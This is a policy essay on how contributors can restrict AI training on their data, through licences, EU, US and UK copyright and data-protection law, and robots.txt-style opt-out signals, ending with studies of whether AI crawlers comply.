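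| NOODL | Anyone, on terms that depend on country | Most uses; commercial limits are disputed | Credit, share-alike; a benefit from richer countries | Unclear |
| Creative Commons NC | Anyone | Non-commercial use | Credit | Only where copyright requires permission |
| RAIL (Stable Diffusion) | Anyone | Anything not on the forbidden list | Passing on the restrictions | Yes, including imitations |

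### When the parties disagree about a purpose

Short descriptions of a purpose can also lead to disputes years later, as happened in Norway's Mímir project. The National Library and two universities trained Norwegian language models with and without copyrighted books and newspapers to assess the value of that material. Some of the newspaper text came under an agreement that allowed its use for "language technology". After seeing the results, some rights holders demanded a reinterpretation of the agreement. The team withheld the affected models, removed about a billion words of newspaper text from the training data, and retrained.

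Both sides had reasonable arguments. A large language model is language technology on any ordinary reading. But the term also covers spelling checkers and search tools, and a publisher who had those in mind might not have agreed to a model that can write news articles. A clause listing the permitted products would have avoided the dispute, but it might have excluded useful products that nobody had thought of yet.

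The rights holders got a much better response than Te Hiku did. The Norwegian team could identify the disputed text, had the computing power to retrain, and worked for public institutions that would need the publishers' cooperation in future. OpenAI faced no such pressure from Māori speakers.

### How licences get lost

Developers who want to comply with a dataset's licence often cannot rely on the terms listed on hosting sites. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace where AI datasets come from, checked more than 1,800 text datasets in *A Large-scale Audit of Dataset Licensing and Attribution in AI* (2024). On popular hosting sites, more than 70% of the datasets had no licence specified, and more than half of the listed licences were wrong. The true terms were often stricter than those listed. By going back to the original papers and web pages, the researchers cut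 the share with no specified licence to around 30%.

Repackaging is a large part of the problem. Someone combines forty small datasets into one, uploads it and picks a single licence from a menu. If the isiXhosa recordings were one of the forty and the uploader picked CC BY, the original legal terms, including the fee for foreign companies, would still exist, but a developer who relied on the label would never see them.

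The initiative's follow-up, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), covered nearly 4,000 datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the content in widely used datasets came from sources with non-commercial restrictions. A dataset's licence may therefore be accurately labelled but more permissive than its compiler had the right to offer.

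One remedy is to put the terms inside the content. A New Zealand government lab uses the Kaitiakitanga licence with Te Hiku's permission. It writes the licence or a reference to it into each image, report or video so that the conditions are "not accidentally lost", according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*. This should work well for people who open a report, but the notice may not survive the filtering that developers do before training.

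### Do restrictive terms damage the commons?

Okorie and Omino met resistance from advocates of open data, who saw NOODL as restricting access to a shared resource. The objection is partly practical, because an open licence lets a student download a dataset and start work immediately. Under NOODL, a volunteer group in Lisbon would first have to find out what benefit the Dholuo community wanted and then provide it. A large company can have its lawyers handle this, so terms meant to restrain powerful users may deter small users more.

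Special licences also make data harder to combine. In *Mafoko*, Marivate, Dzingirai and colleagues (2025) gathered over 25,000 entries from South African terminology lists and released nearly all of them under NOODL. They had to leave one robotics glossary of 100 entries under CC BY-NC-SA because its share-alike terms were incompatible with NOODL's. This was a minor problem with seven sources, but it could be a larger one in a pretraining collection, which may have thousands.

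The communities answer that equal terms favour whoever has the most computing power. Okorie and Omino illustrate this with a story based on their conversations with African researchers. Four friends build a dataset in 20 African languages, and their funder releases it under CC0. A global technology company quickly uses it to build a translation tool, which it sells at a price that local schools and start-ups can't afford. Everybody has the same right to use the data, but only the company has the servers, staff and money to bring out a product first. Omino told Tarkowski that communities were willing to share, but that "the way open is existing right now is actually harming them".

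This is a good reason to treat users differently, though country is a rough measure of power. Tarkowski notes that in April 2026 China counted as a developing country under NOODL, so its largest AI companies would have owed no benefit, while the Lisbon volunteers would have owed one. Even if the World Bank reclassified China, the licence would give its companies five years to comply. Critics from Lelapa AI argued for separating Africa from everywhere else, as Esethu does. A test based on size would address the problem more directly. Meta used one in its 2023 Llama 2 licence, which required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request separate permission.

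The communities' bargaining position also depends on what other data is available. *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) released 3,000 hours of speech in seven South African languages under CC BY, which allows anyone to use it commercially. About 504 of those hours are in isiXhosa, and a foreign company could use them for free instead of paying for the ten hours under Esethu. *Swivuriso* also raises the open-data concern that researchers in poorer countries struggle to get restricted datasets. Several people who worked on it, including Okorie and Vukosi Marivate, also helped build the restricted alternatives, in Marivate's case as an author of *The Esethu Framework*.

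Even where no open substitute exists, the owners of a public dataset may be unable to trace people who break its licence terms, let alone sue them, as Okorie and Omino concede.

### Attempts at standard terms

Standard licences would reduce the confusion if they dealt with models explicitly. The Community Data License Agreement, which the Linux Foundation updated in 2021, does this. Its permissive version places no conditions on "results", which include machine learning models. That gives developers certainty but leaves contributors with no control over what happens after training.

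*Towards Standardization of Data Licenses* (2019) proposed the Montreal Data License, which would let data owners choose which uses to permit from a set of options. An owner could, for instance, allow research but not commercial use of a model, or allow a company to use a model internally but not sell it. This limits purposes much better than a single non-commercial clause because it treats the data, the model and the model's output separately.

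RAIL licences have had the opposite problem, with too many versions in use. McDuff and colleagues counted roughly 40,000 software and model repositories under such licences by the end of 2023. They argued for "standardized customization", in which licensors use software to assemble their terms from a shared set of clauses. A medical dataset could then have its own restrictions, written in standard wording.

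Creative Commons had already offered a standard licence with regional terms. *Developing Nations 2.0* divided countries as NOODL does, allowing free use only in those the World Bank did not class as high-income. Creative Commons retired it in 2007 because few people used it and because it did not make works free worldwide. NOODL adds the benefit clause, which gives owners a reason to choose it that they did not have with the earlier licence.

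Labels may be easier to standardise than contracts. Kukutai describes ten Biocultural labels, which Māori and American researchers designed for genetic and environmental data. Communities can attach a label to data to show that consent conditions apply, or that they are open to commercial use. Three tribes have applied them to a national database of plants, fungi and microbes. The labels have no legal force of their own, so they mainly help researchers who already want to respect the community's wishes. For everyone else, Okorie and Omino want governments to set and enforce a standard for how AI developers use other people's datasets.

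## Which restrictions does the law enforce?

Contributors can write almost any condition they like, but a court will enforce it only if some branch of law supports it. Three branches matter most. Contract law holds people to their agreements. Copyright lets the owner of a text, picture or recording stop others from copying it, unless an exception applies. Data protection law limits what organisations may do with information about living people, regardless of who owns the copyright.

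Copyright, data protection and contract law can all apply to the same item, and each supports a different mix of restrictions. If a patient writes about her illness on a hospital's members-only forum, she owns the copyright, the post is her personal data, and everyone who joined the forum agreed to its terms.

| Law | Limit by purpose | Limit by beneficiary | Limit by developer |
|---|---|---|---|
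| Contract | Yes, against those who agreed | Yes, against those who agreed | Yes, against those who agreed |
| Copyright | Yes, through a licence, unless an exception allows the copying | Same | Same; an opt-out may also name one developer |
| Data protection | Yes, for personal data, though the collector chooses the purpose | No | Partly: each organisation needs its own legal ground |

### Contracts and website terms

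The hospital in the first section could use a contract to forbid the use of its notes for insurance pricing, let only one named company hold them, and reserve the finished tool for local clinics. Under English law, the contract could also let outsiders, such as the patients, enforce it. Remedies are harder, because courts usually award the loss that a breach caused, and a hospital may lose no money when an insurer misuses its notes. Its lawyers would therefore want a right to stop the misuse as well as a claim for damages.

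Website terms are much weaker, because a crawler that never logs in may not have agreed to anything. In 2024 a federal judge in California rejected Meta's contract claim against Bright Data, a company that collects web data, because Meta's terms did not forbid collecting public pages while logged out. Later that year another judge in the same court dismissed X's claims against Bright Data, holding that federal copyright law overrides X's private scheme to control the copying of posts that belonged to its users.

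### What EU copyright lets developers copy

The EU's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as any automated analysis of digital text and data that generates information, such as patterns or trends. Article 3 lets research organisations, such as universities, and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries, copy works they can lawfully access and mine them for scientific research. The copyright owner cannot refuse, and contract terms that prohibit this mining are unenforceable. A research organisation does not qualify if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results.

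Article 4 covers everyone else and every other purpose, including commercial ones. Under this article, the owner can refuse by expressly reserving the right to mine. For material on the web, the reservation should be machine-readable.

When an owner opts out, ordinary copyright rules apply again, so a developer needs her permission and she can attach conditions to it. She might allow medical research, or let only African companies train on her work. Without an opt-out, developers with lawful access don't need her permission, so she can't set conditions. Under the Esethu licence, for example, foreign companies must pay for commercial use of the isiXhosa recordings, but a company training in the EU could argue that Article 4 already lets it copy recordings it can lawfully download. To protect the fee, the owners would need to expressly reserve their rights in a form that software can recognise.

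Copyright is also territorial, and many developers train in the United States. The EU's AI Act is meant to close this gap. Under Article 53(1)(c), anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for finding and respecting Article 4 opt-outs. According to the Act's preamble, this duty applies wherever the training took place. The European Commission can fine a provider that ignores it, but the Act gives the contributor no right to payment.

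A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how to comply. Signatories promise to obey robots.txt, to keep their crawlers away from known piracy sites, to accept complaints from rights holders and not to circumvent paywalls. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed, while Meta refused. Signatories also commit to following other widely used opt-out formats, but the code doesn't specify which ones qualify. The Commission consulted on that question until 23 January 2026, according to the law firm CMS.

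### The Szpunar opinion

The first generative AI case to reach the EU's highest court involved a Hungarian website's article about the singer Kozsó, who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. When somebody asked Google's chatbot Gemini for a summary, it described a 25-metre pool that the article had never mentioned (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). The site's owner, Like Company, sued Google over both the training of Gemini's models and the chatbot's answers. It relied on a separate right that EU law gives press publishers over online uses of their publications, and did not claim copyright in the articles.

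In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice, recommended that the judges decline to answer the questions about training because they were hypothetical. Nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and he did not regard training as an "online use" of a press publication. He answered the questions anyway for completeness, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He concluded that the mining exception generally allows developers to train on protected works.

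He reasoned that training involves copying, so developers need the exception. He then applied copyright's "three-step test", which allows exceptions only in special cases that don't conflict with normal sales of a work or unreasonably harm its owner. He found no reason in the test to read the exception more narrowly.

Szpunar attached two conditions, according to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026). Developers must have lawful access, so they may not take works from obvious pirate sites or break technical protections. They must also respect opt-outs. Site owners can opt out through a robots.txt file, including with Google-Extended, a label in that file that refuses Google's AI training. Even a sentence in a site's terms of use could be enough if current crawlers can reliably understand it.

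Google-Extended applies only to Google. If the judges agree with Szpunar, copyright law would enforce an owner's choice to refuse one developer while letting others train. But an owner who has not opted out cannot control what the trained model is for.

Szpunar treated chatbot answers separately. When Gemini answers a question about the news, it can retrieve an article from the web and use it to write the reply. He considered this an online use, which may infringe the publisher's right if the chatbot reaches the article unlawfully, for instance by bypassing a paywall. It may also infringe if the answer follows the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Anyone may still repeat the facts. Szpunar rejected Google's argument that publishers implicitly permit chatbots to reuse free articles, but he thought the dolphin summary probably did not infringe.

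This right gives publishers some control over retrieval even where training is lawful, but it protects their wording and paywalls, not the information they gathered. A newspaper that spent months uncovering a scandal could not use the right to stop a chatbot from reporting the scandal in different words.

The judges have begun deliberating but have not ruled. They often follow an Advocate General's advice, but they don't have to. Advocate General Szpunar reserves the right to refine his views on the hypothetical questions in later cases (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). If the judges follow his advice not to answer those questions, the judgment could settle a good deal about chatbot answers without settling anything about training.

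### Two lines of German rulings

In Germany, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that built a free dataset of almost six billion image-text pairs. In 2021, LAION downloaded one of his photographs from a picture agency's website to check whether its description matched. LAION stored the web address and the description, but not the picture. The agency's website prohibited access by automated programs.

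In December 2025 the Hamburg appeal court ruled that both mining exceptions covered the download. It held that an opt-out is machine-readable only if software can interpret it well enough to skip the work automatically. The agency's ban, written in ordinary language, did not pass that test with the technology of 2021. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) questions whether a court would reach the same result on the same facts in 2025, since language models can now extract meaning from ordinary text. In October 2025 a Danish court had accepted a ban posted on a public web page as an adequate opt-out, while an Amsterdam court had required an opt-out that automated systems could detect and process.

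Kneschke took the case to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which heard it on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge confirmed that the download was a copy and said that the court would have to refer any open question of EU law to the EU Court of Justice, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) reports that a decision is due on 17 December.

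Even if LAION finally won, commercial developers would still need an exception of their own, because the dataset contains links and anyone who trains on the pictures has to download them again. For a company, that exception would normally be Article 4, and an opt-out that came too late to affect LAION could still apply to the company's later download.

The Munich regional court has been much more favourable to rights holders. In November 2025 it ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists in Germany. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of well-known songs in response to simple prompts. The court held that a model that has memorised lyrics contains copies of them, and that the mining exception does not cover those copies.

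On 31 July 2026 GEMA won again in the same court, against the music generator Suno. The case concerned six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Suno denied copying works directly but admitted using "Forever Young", among others, during development. The court barred Suno from copying certain works or training on them without permission, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), from the music site laut.de. The ruling is not final, and OpenAI's appeal in the earlier case is still pending.

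The Hamburg and Munich rulings can both be right, because analysing a picture and storing a song are different acts. But the Munich approach mainly helps owners of famous works, because models tend to memorise text that appears many times in the training data, such as the lyrics of a hit song. An oral history in Mada that appears once will probably leave no recognisable copy in the model, even if the model learned something about the language from it.

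### Who wants the opt-out changed?

Rights holders object that they have to do the work of opting out, and many would prefer developers to get a licence first. SAA, which represents screenwriters and directors, points to early government efforts in Spain and France to encourage licensing. In November 2024, Spain proposed an extended collective licence, which lets one organisation license the works of people who never joined it, but then withdrew the plan.

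Publishers also doubt that they can bargain at all. Schrepel (2026) argues in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* that Szpunar assumes they can, but that no competition authority has found this to be true. Schrepel counts 34 assumptions about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. A right to refuse Google is of little use to a small news site that depends on the readers Google sends it.

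Developers mostly want to keep Article 4 as it is. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry's association, opposes a duty to pay, arguing that training required the web crawl as a whole but no single work in it. That is a fair objection to pricing each web page separately, but a weaker one to a collective fee, since developers did need the whole crawl.

*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief for the Lisbon Council think tank in Brussels, also defends the opt-out. Meta funded the research. Biga calls the opt-out balanced, though he thinks an unrestricted exception would bring more growth. He adds that copyright would still protect creators when a model's output copies their work. That protection wouldn't help someone who objects to what a model is used for and whose words never appear in its answers.

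Both sides complain that there is no agreed way to express an opt-out. In *Copyright & AI*, Wham (2026) warns the Commission against mandating flawed mechanisms and prefers international standards. Wham was writing for a project of the CCIA, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta. Waiting for a standard suits developers better than contributors, because developers can keep training in the meantime.

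Open-access groups worry instead that rules aimed at large companies will hamper libraries and universities. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to a Commission consultation, calls for a broader Article 3, a standard opt-out and an EU register of opt-outs. It also calls for a research exception that contracts cannot override and that allows partnerships with companies. The exception would help a public laboratory that needs a company's computers. But it would also take away the power that groups such as Te Hiku Media most want to keep, the power to refuse use of their material, at least where researchers can lawfully access that material in Europe.

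Some independent scholars share part of this concern. *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a rash decision in Like Company could push Europe towards a "licensing economy", in which multinationals would sell AI as a service and creators might still neither give real consent nor receive a fair share of the money.

Any payment scheme may also have to let contributors allow free use of their work. In a separate opinion on Belgian law, Szpunar argued that press publishers must remain able to refuse online use of their publications or allow it for free, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026). He was not discussing AI training, but the same principle would protect a contributor who wants to charge companies and let universities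 train for free.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

The United States has no specific exception for text and data mining. Verfassungsblog (2025) contrasts the EU's specific rules with American "fair use", a general defence that two lower courts had by then applied to training. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Purpose matters a great deal, but the judge assesses it, and a contributor can neither set it nor defeat the defence by opting out.

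In June 2025, Judge William Alsup held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books was fair use, as was scanning printed copies that Anthropic had bought, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. It agreed to destroy the pirated files but kept its models.

In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the writers who sued had produced too little evidence of harm to their market. He thought training without permission would often be illegal where a model could flood the market with competing works. Earlier that year, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, another judge had rejected Ross's fair use defense for training a legal search tool on a competitor's material, and Ross appealed.

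An American contributor therefore has the best chance of winning a copyright claim when the developer used pirated copies or competes with the contributor directly. A contributor who objects to a model's use in the military or in insurance pricing has no obvious copyright claim if the training itself was fair use.

Settlements can impose purpose restrictions that the rulings do not. Universal Music settled with the music generator Udio in October 2025 and agreed to license a new service, planned for 2026. The companies said that Udio would train it on authorised music and keep users' creations inside the platform. Universal could obtain this restriction because it owned a huge catalogue and had already sued.

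The United Kingdom has a stricter rule. An exception from 2014 allows mining only for non-commercial research, so a company that trains in Britain on copyright works generally needs permission. In December 2024 the government proposed to copy the EU's opt-out. Artists and publishers protested. In March 2026 the government said the opt-out was no longer its preferred option, and the 2014 exception remained in force.

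Its practical reach is small, because developers can train elsewhere. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London but dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's remaining copyright claim, holding that the model was not an infringing copy because it did not store the pictures. A week later the Munich court reached nearly the opposite conclusion about song lyrics.

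### Personal data

Purpose limitation applies by law, so nobody has to negotiate it. When organisations assess whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one, the GDPR requires them to consider how closely the two purposes are related, the context in which the data was collected, how sensitive the data is, the possible consequences for the people concerned, and any safeguards. The GDPR generally treats scientific research as compatible if suitable safeguards are in place.

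The hospital's notes could probably be used for research into diagnosis, but probably not for insurance pricing. But the rule protects only information about identifiable living people, so it doesn't protect a landscape photographer's pictures or a writer's novel. The collector also chooses the purpose, so a company that announces from the start that it will use people's posts to develop AI has little need to argue that a later use is compatible with the original one.

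People have two further rights. They can object when an organisation relies on its "legitimate interests" instead of their consent. The organisation must then stop using the data, unless it can show compelling reasons that outweigh theirs. They can also demand erasure, for example after a successful objection, after withdrawing consent, or if the organisation processed the data unlawfully. Removing a post's influence from a finished model is harder than deleting the post from a training collection.

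Meta's plan to train AI models on Europeans' public posts tested these rules. Meta paused the plan in June 2024 at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator in the EU, and resumed it in May 2025 with clearer notices and an easier objection form. The plan covered adults' public posts and what people asked Meta's chatbot. A German consumer group sought an injunction, but the Cologne appeal court refused. The court provisionally found that Meta had a legitimate interest and no less intrusive way to pursue it that would be equally effective. It also found, again provisionally, that users could object or make their posts private.

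In August 2024 the Irish regulator took X to court over its use of public posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop using posts it had collected from Europeans between May and August. In both cases the regulator concentrated on whether people knew about the training in time and could refuse, and did not object to training as such.

The European Data Protection Board takes a similar position. In its 2024 opinion, the Board considers what people could reasonably expect and suggests an unconditional opt-out, offered before training, as one safeguard. This works fairly well for a company's own users, because the company can email them, but someone who appears in a friend's public post may never learn that there is anything to object to. Users who do hear about it usually get a single yes-or-no choice about AI training, so they cannot allow their data to train a medical model but not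 an advertising one.

The EU may soon change these rules. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would state that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest. It would also give people an unconditional right to object, so a developer could no longer override an objection by citing compelling reasons. Research would count as compatible with the original purpose without a separate assessment, and the definition of research would be broad enough to include work with a commercial aim. Contributors who never objected would lose the most, because the limit on purposes would loosen and they would not benefit from the stronger right to object. None of this was law as of June 2026.

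### Should purpose limitation apply to models?

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose limiting a model to the purposes for which its training data was collected, whoever uses it. Suppose the psychiatric patients in their example agree to research, and the researchers anonymise the recordings before training a model to detect depression. Under the GDPR alone, an employer could still use the model to screen job applicants. The patients cannot object to this screening because the model no longer contains their personal data. Nor can the applicants object to the training, which did not use their data.

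Their rule would protect both groups, and it would not depend on anybody noticing a misuse of their own data.

The AI Act already covers part of this. It classes health and life insurance pricing and the screening of job applicants as high-risk uses. Once the rules for high-risk uses apply, providers will have to manage risks, document their work and allow for human oversight. These duties don't require the employer to ask what the patients agreed to.

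One objection is that a fixed purpose would block good uses as well as bad ones. If the depression model also turned out to detect early Parkinson's disease, the researchers would need new permission. They could not ask the patients, because the anonymised data would no longer identify them. If the patients had set up a data trust beforehand, it could approve new purposes on their behalf.

Vague wording is another risk. "Improving health" could cover an insurer's wellness programme, while a narrower phrase might exclude a hospital's triage tool. A regulator would have to judge which descriptions are specific enough and then find out what thousands of companies do with their models. The rule would be hardest on developers who build general models or release their weights.

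Legislators could instead ban the harmful use directly. A ban on using inferred depression to reject job applicants would apply to every model, including one trained on data that came with no conditions. It would also be simpler to enforce, because an inspector could examine the hiring process without reconstructing the history of a training set. This seems the better tool for harms that legislators can name in advance. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's rule has the advantage for harms they can't, because a developer would need a permitted purpose before using the model, even if parliament had not yet banned that particular use.

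## Can websites tell crawlers what their content may be used for, and do crawlers comply?

EU copyright law lets site owners refuse commercial text and data mining if they do so in a form that software can read. They usually use robots.txt, a plain text file at a fixed address on each site. Martijn Koster proposed the format in 1994, when the main worry was that crawlers would overload servers. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a formal version in 2022.

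### How robots.txt works

A well-behaved crawler requests robots.txt before it fetches anything else. The file contains groups of rules, and each group begins with the names of the crawlers it applies to. The following file blocks the crawler that collects training data for OpenAI but admits the one that builds OpenAI's search index:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /
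```

The slash stands for every page on the site. A crawler follows the group that lists its name. If no group names it, it follows the group marked with an asterisk, and if there is no such group, it may fetch everything. The file above therefore places no limits on Anthropic's or Google's crawlers.

*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes crawlers that collect training data, crawlers that index pages for AI search, and crawlers that fetch a page when somebody asks an assistant about it. OpenAI runs one of each, so a site owner can allow or block each one separately in robots.txt. Nothing in the file refers to training or search, so the owner has to know what each crawler is for. The owner also has to trust OpenAI to keep the two uses separate, because owners cannot check whether a page fetched for search is later used for training.

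Google and Apple each use one crawler for several purposes, and a site that blocks Googlebot risks disappearing from Google Search. Google therefore lets site owners disallow Google-Extended in robots.txt. Google-Extended is not a separate crawler, so Googlebot still fetches the page, but Google promises not to train its Gemini models on it. Applebot-Extended works the same way for Apple. A site's logs show whether OpenAI's GPTBot fetched its pages, but they can't show whether Google used a page for training.

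The company also decides which purposes get a separate name. Google-Extended does not cover the AI summaries in Google's search results. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* that Google has since offered an opt-out for AI search, and that the European Commission asked publishers to say by 28 August 2026 whether it was good enough. The problem extends beyond Google. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that mixed-use crawlers make more than a third of classified crawler requests. Blocking one of these crawlers to stop training can also make a site harder to find.

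These controls would be little help to the hospital from the first section. If it published its treatment guidelines online, it could not use robots.txt to allow crawling for diagnosis research but block crawling for insurance pricing, because no company runs a separate crawler for each purpose.

### Newer signals

The Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the internet's technical design, reports that it held a workshop in September 2024 on practical ways to opt out of AI. Several groups have since tried to let website owners set rules for particular uses of their content instead of particular crawlers.

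**The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep)** is the oldest of these signals. A group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published it in 2022 for the EU's text and data mining exception. An owner sets a field called "tdm-reservation" to 1, either for a website or inside an ebook or PDF. This reserves the owner's rights without ruling out a licence, and the owner can link to a policy that explains how to get one. W3C's *TDM Reservation Protocol*, a presentation from late 2025, lists major newspapers and major trade and academic publishers among the adopters.

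The reservation covers all mining at once, which may be too broad. Search engines also use AI to process pages, so a blanket reservation could mean that they need permission before indexing a site. Members of the group recommend using robots.txt to allow search crawlers, but the protocol does not specify how the reservation and robots.txt interact, as a later W3C message acknowledges. The policy file could be much more precise, because its underlying language already supports conditions on purpose, region and type of user. The group has drafted an example that permits mining for any purpose except AI training. But a condition only works if the developer's software reads the policy and the publisher and developer interpret its terms the same way.

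**The IETF's AI preferences** are an attempt to agree on those terms. An owner would add a line such as "Content-Usage: train-ai=n" to robots.txt or to the information a server sends with each page. In late 2025 the draft had separate terms for automated processing in general, AI training, AI output and search. According to a message from Le Meur (2026) to the TDMRep group, only search and "foundation model production" remained by March 2026, and members were still arguing about what counted as search. They had set aside the use of content as material for a model's answers because they could not agree on its terms or scope. Book publishers care particularly about that use, while news publishers also want to be able to opt out of AI search.

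Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice have promised to follow future versions of robots.txt if the IETF shows that they are workable, as the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) explains. In October 2026, Creative Commons told the Commission that there was still no agreed standard for opt-outs.

In September 2025, Cloudflare introduced **content signals** for robots.txt without waiting for the IETF to agree on a standard. The three signals are "search", "ai-input" for material a model uses in its answers, and "ai-train". Cloudflare provides security and hosting services to 22.7% of websites, according to *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), which gives the figure for May 2026. It added the signals to the robots.txt files it manages for more than 3.8 million domains, allowing search and refusing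 training by default, so their wide adoption mostly reflects Cloudflare's choice of default. Le Meur reports that Cloudflare is prepared to switch to the IETF's terms if the IETF ever settles them.

**Really Simple Licensing (RSL)** comes from a group of publishers and internet companies that includes Reddit and Yahoo. Owners add a line to robots.txt that links to a licence file, where they can separate training from AI answers and search, distinguish commercial users from schools, specify countries, and ask for payment. A Kenyan community could, for example, offer its Dholuo texts free to schools and charge companies. When RSL's backers launched the project in September 2025, no large AI developer had publicly agreed to honour it. They released version 1.0 that December with the support of more than 1,500 media organisations.

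In June 2025, Creative Commons proposed **CC signals**, which let owners accept AI use of their content on certain conditions. The developer might have to give credit, contribute money or other support to the owner or the wider commons, or keep the resulting system open. In its October 2026 submission, Creative Commons asked the EU to support people's ability to choose conditional access, while protecting uses in the public interest.

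| Signal | What an owner can express | Status |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Which crawlers may fetch which pages | IETF standard since 2022; very widely used |
| TDMRep | All mining rights reserved, with a link to terms | Published by a W3C group, not a formal standard; major publishers use it |
| IETF AI preferences | Search and model production, in the March 2026 draft | No agreed standard in October 2026 |
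| Cloudflare content signals | Search, AI input, AI training | In use since September 2025, on millions of sites by default |
| RSL | Uses, types of user, countries, payment | Version 1.0 since December 2025; over 1,500 supporters at release |
| CC signals | Credit, contributions, openness | Proposed in June 2025; still seeking EU support in October 2026 |

Most of these terms describe a stage in an AI company's work, such as indexing, training or answering. Engineers can apply them because they know which system a page is about to enter. They usually don't know whether a customer will use the finished model for medicine or insurance, so even with a perfect vocabulary, the hospital's condition would still depend on contracts and the law. RSL comes closer to a beneficiary restriction because a developer at least knows which country it is in and whether it is a school.

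### The Commission's missing list

The EU could decide which of these signals developers have to follow. According to Open Future (2026), signatories of the Code of Practice must follow robots.txt and other suitable protocols that either come from standards bodies or are generally agreed on through an inclusive EU process. After consulting on which protocols might be generally agreed on, the Commission planned to hold workshops, publish a list and review it at least every two years (CADE, *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*).

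By early December 2026 the Commission had not published the list. The consultation covered seven protocols and revealed strong disagreement, according to CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?*. Participants still disagreed at a workshop on 2 June 2026, and the Commission postponed the next one, according to *Copyright & AI*, an article by Boniface de Champris for a project of the technology trade group CCIA.

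Much of the argument is about whether a refusal should be attached to the website or to the file. CEPIC, which represents picture agencies, wants the Commission to recognise IPTC metadata, the fields inside an image file that hold details such as the photographer's name and rights. An agency's pictures mostly appear on its customers' sites, where the agency has no control over robots.txt. De Champris objects that anyone can alter metadata, that websites routinely strip it out, and that it doesn't reliably show who owns a picture. His point about ownership is serious, since a false claim could block material that its real owner wants to share. Many files do lose their metadata, but that seems a poor reason to ignore a refusal in a file that still has one.

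The Commission has also looked into a central registry. Software would compute a digital fingerprint from the content of each registered work, and developers could compare their data against the fingerprints wherever they had found it, which would help with copies that have lost their labels. The study behind the idea called current opt-outs "frequently fragmented, unevenly implemented and, in many cases, insufficiently effective in practice", according to Pinsent Masons. Someone would still have to check who owns each work, and the registry would lack works whose owners had never heard of it.

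The European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines advise developers who collect personal data to avoid sites that block scraping through robots.txt, a similar file called ai.txt, or CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors. Comments on the draft closed on 30 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*).

### How much of the web refuses?

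In the best-known count, from 2024, Longpre and colleagues used the Internet Archive's old copies of robots.txt files and terms of service to track restrictions from 2016 to April 2024 on 14,000 web domains behind three large text collections. By April 2024, sites holding about 5% of the text in C4, one of the three collections, had fully barred at least one crawler run by an AI developer or a web archive, up from around 1% in mid-2023. Among the largest and best-maintained sources in C4, the share was more than 28%.

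Terms of service restricted far more of C4, about 45%. A developer who obeyed every robots.txt file would therefore still have used at least 40% of C4 against the sites' written terms. The 45% figure is not quite comparable with the robots.txt figure, which leaves out sites that closed only some of their pages. Terms of service can also be more specific than robots.txt, for instance by allowing only non-commercial use. But most crawlers don't read them, and Longpre and colleagues often found that a site's terms didn't match its robots.txt file.

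Growth in restrictions on AI crawlers then slowed, at least among popular sites. Liu and colleagues tracked 40,455 such sites until October 2024, when roughly one in ten fully barred at least one AI crawler by name. Among the largest sites, the share was 12–14% and had begun to fall. Over about a year, 484 sites removed their explicit restrictions on GPTBot, many after their owners had signed licensing deals with OpenAI. According to *terms.txt*, GPTBot has since become both the AI crawler that sites most often refuse by name and the one they most often explicitly allow.

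Counts of robots.txt files also miss sites that refuse to serve a crawler. Liu and colleagues found that 14% of the 10,000 most popular sites blocked two of Anthropic's crawlers this way. Only 2% of those sites also named the two crawlers in robots.txt.

### Do crawlers comply?

Liu and colleagues ran two small websites for six months, from September 2024 to March 2025. One site's robots.txt file barred all crawlers with an asterisk, and the other's barred AI crawlers by name. Nine AI crawlers visited without being prompted. Seven obeyed the file, including those that collect training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Bytespider, run by TikTok's owner, ByteDance, read the file but ignored it. OpenAI's ChatGPT-User visited once without reading it.

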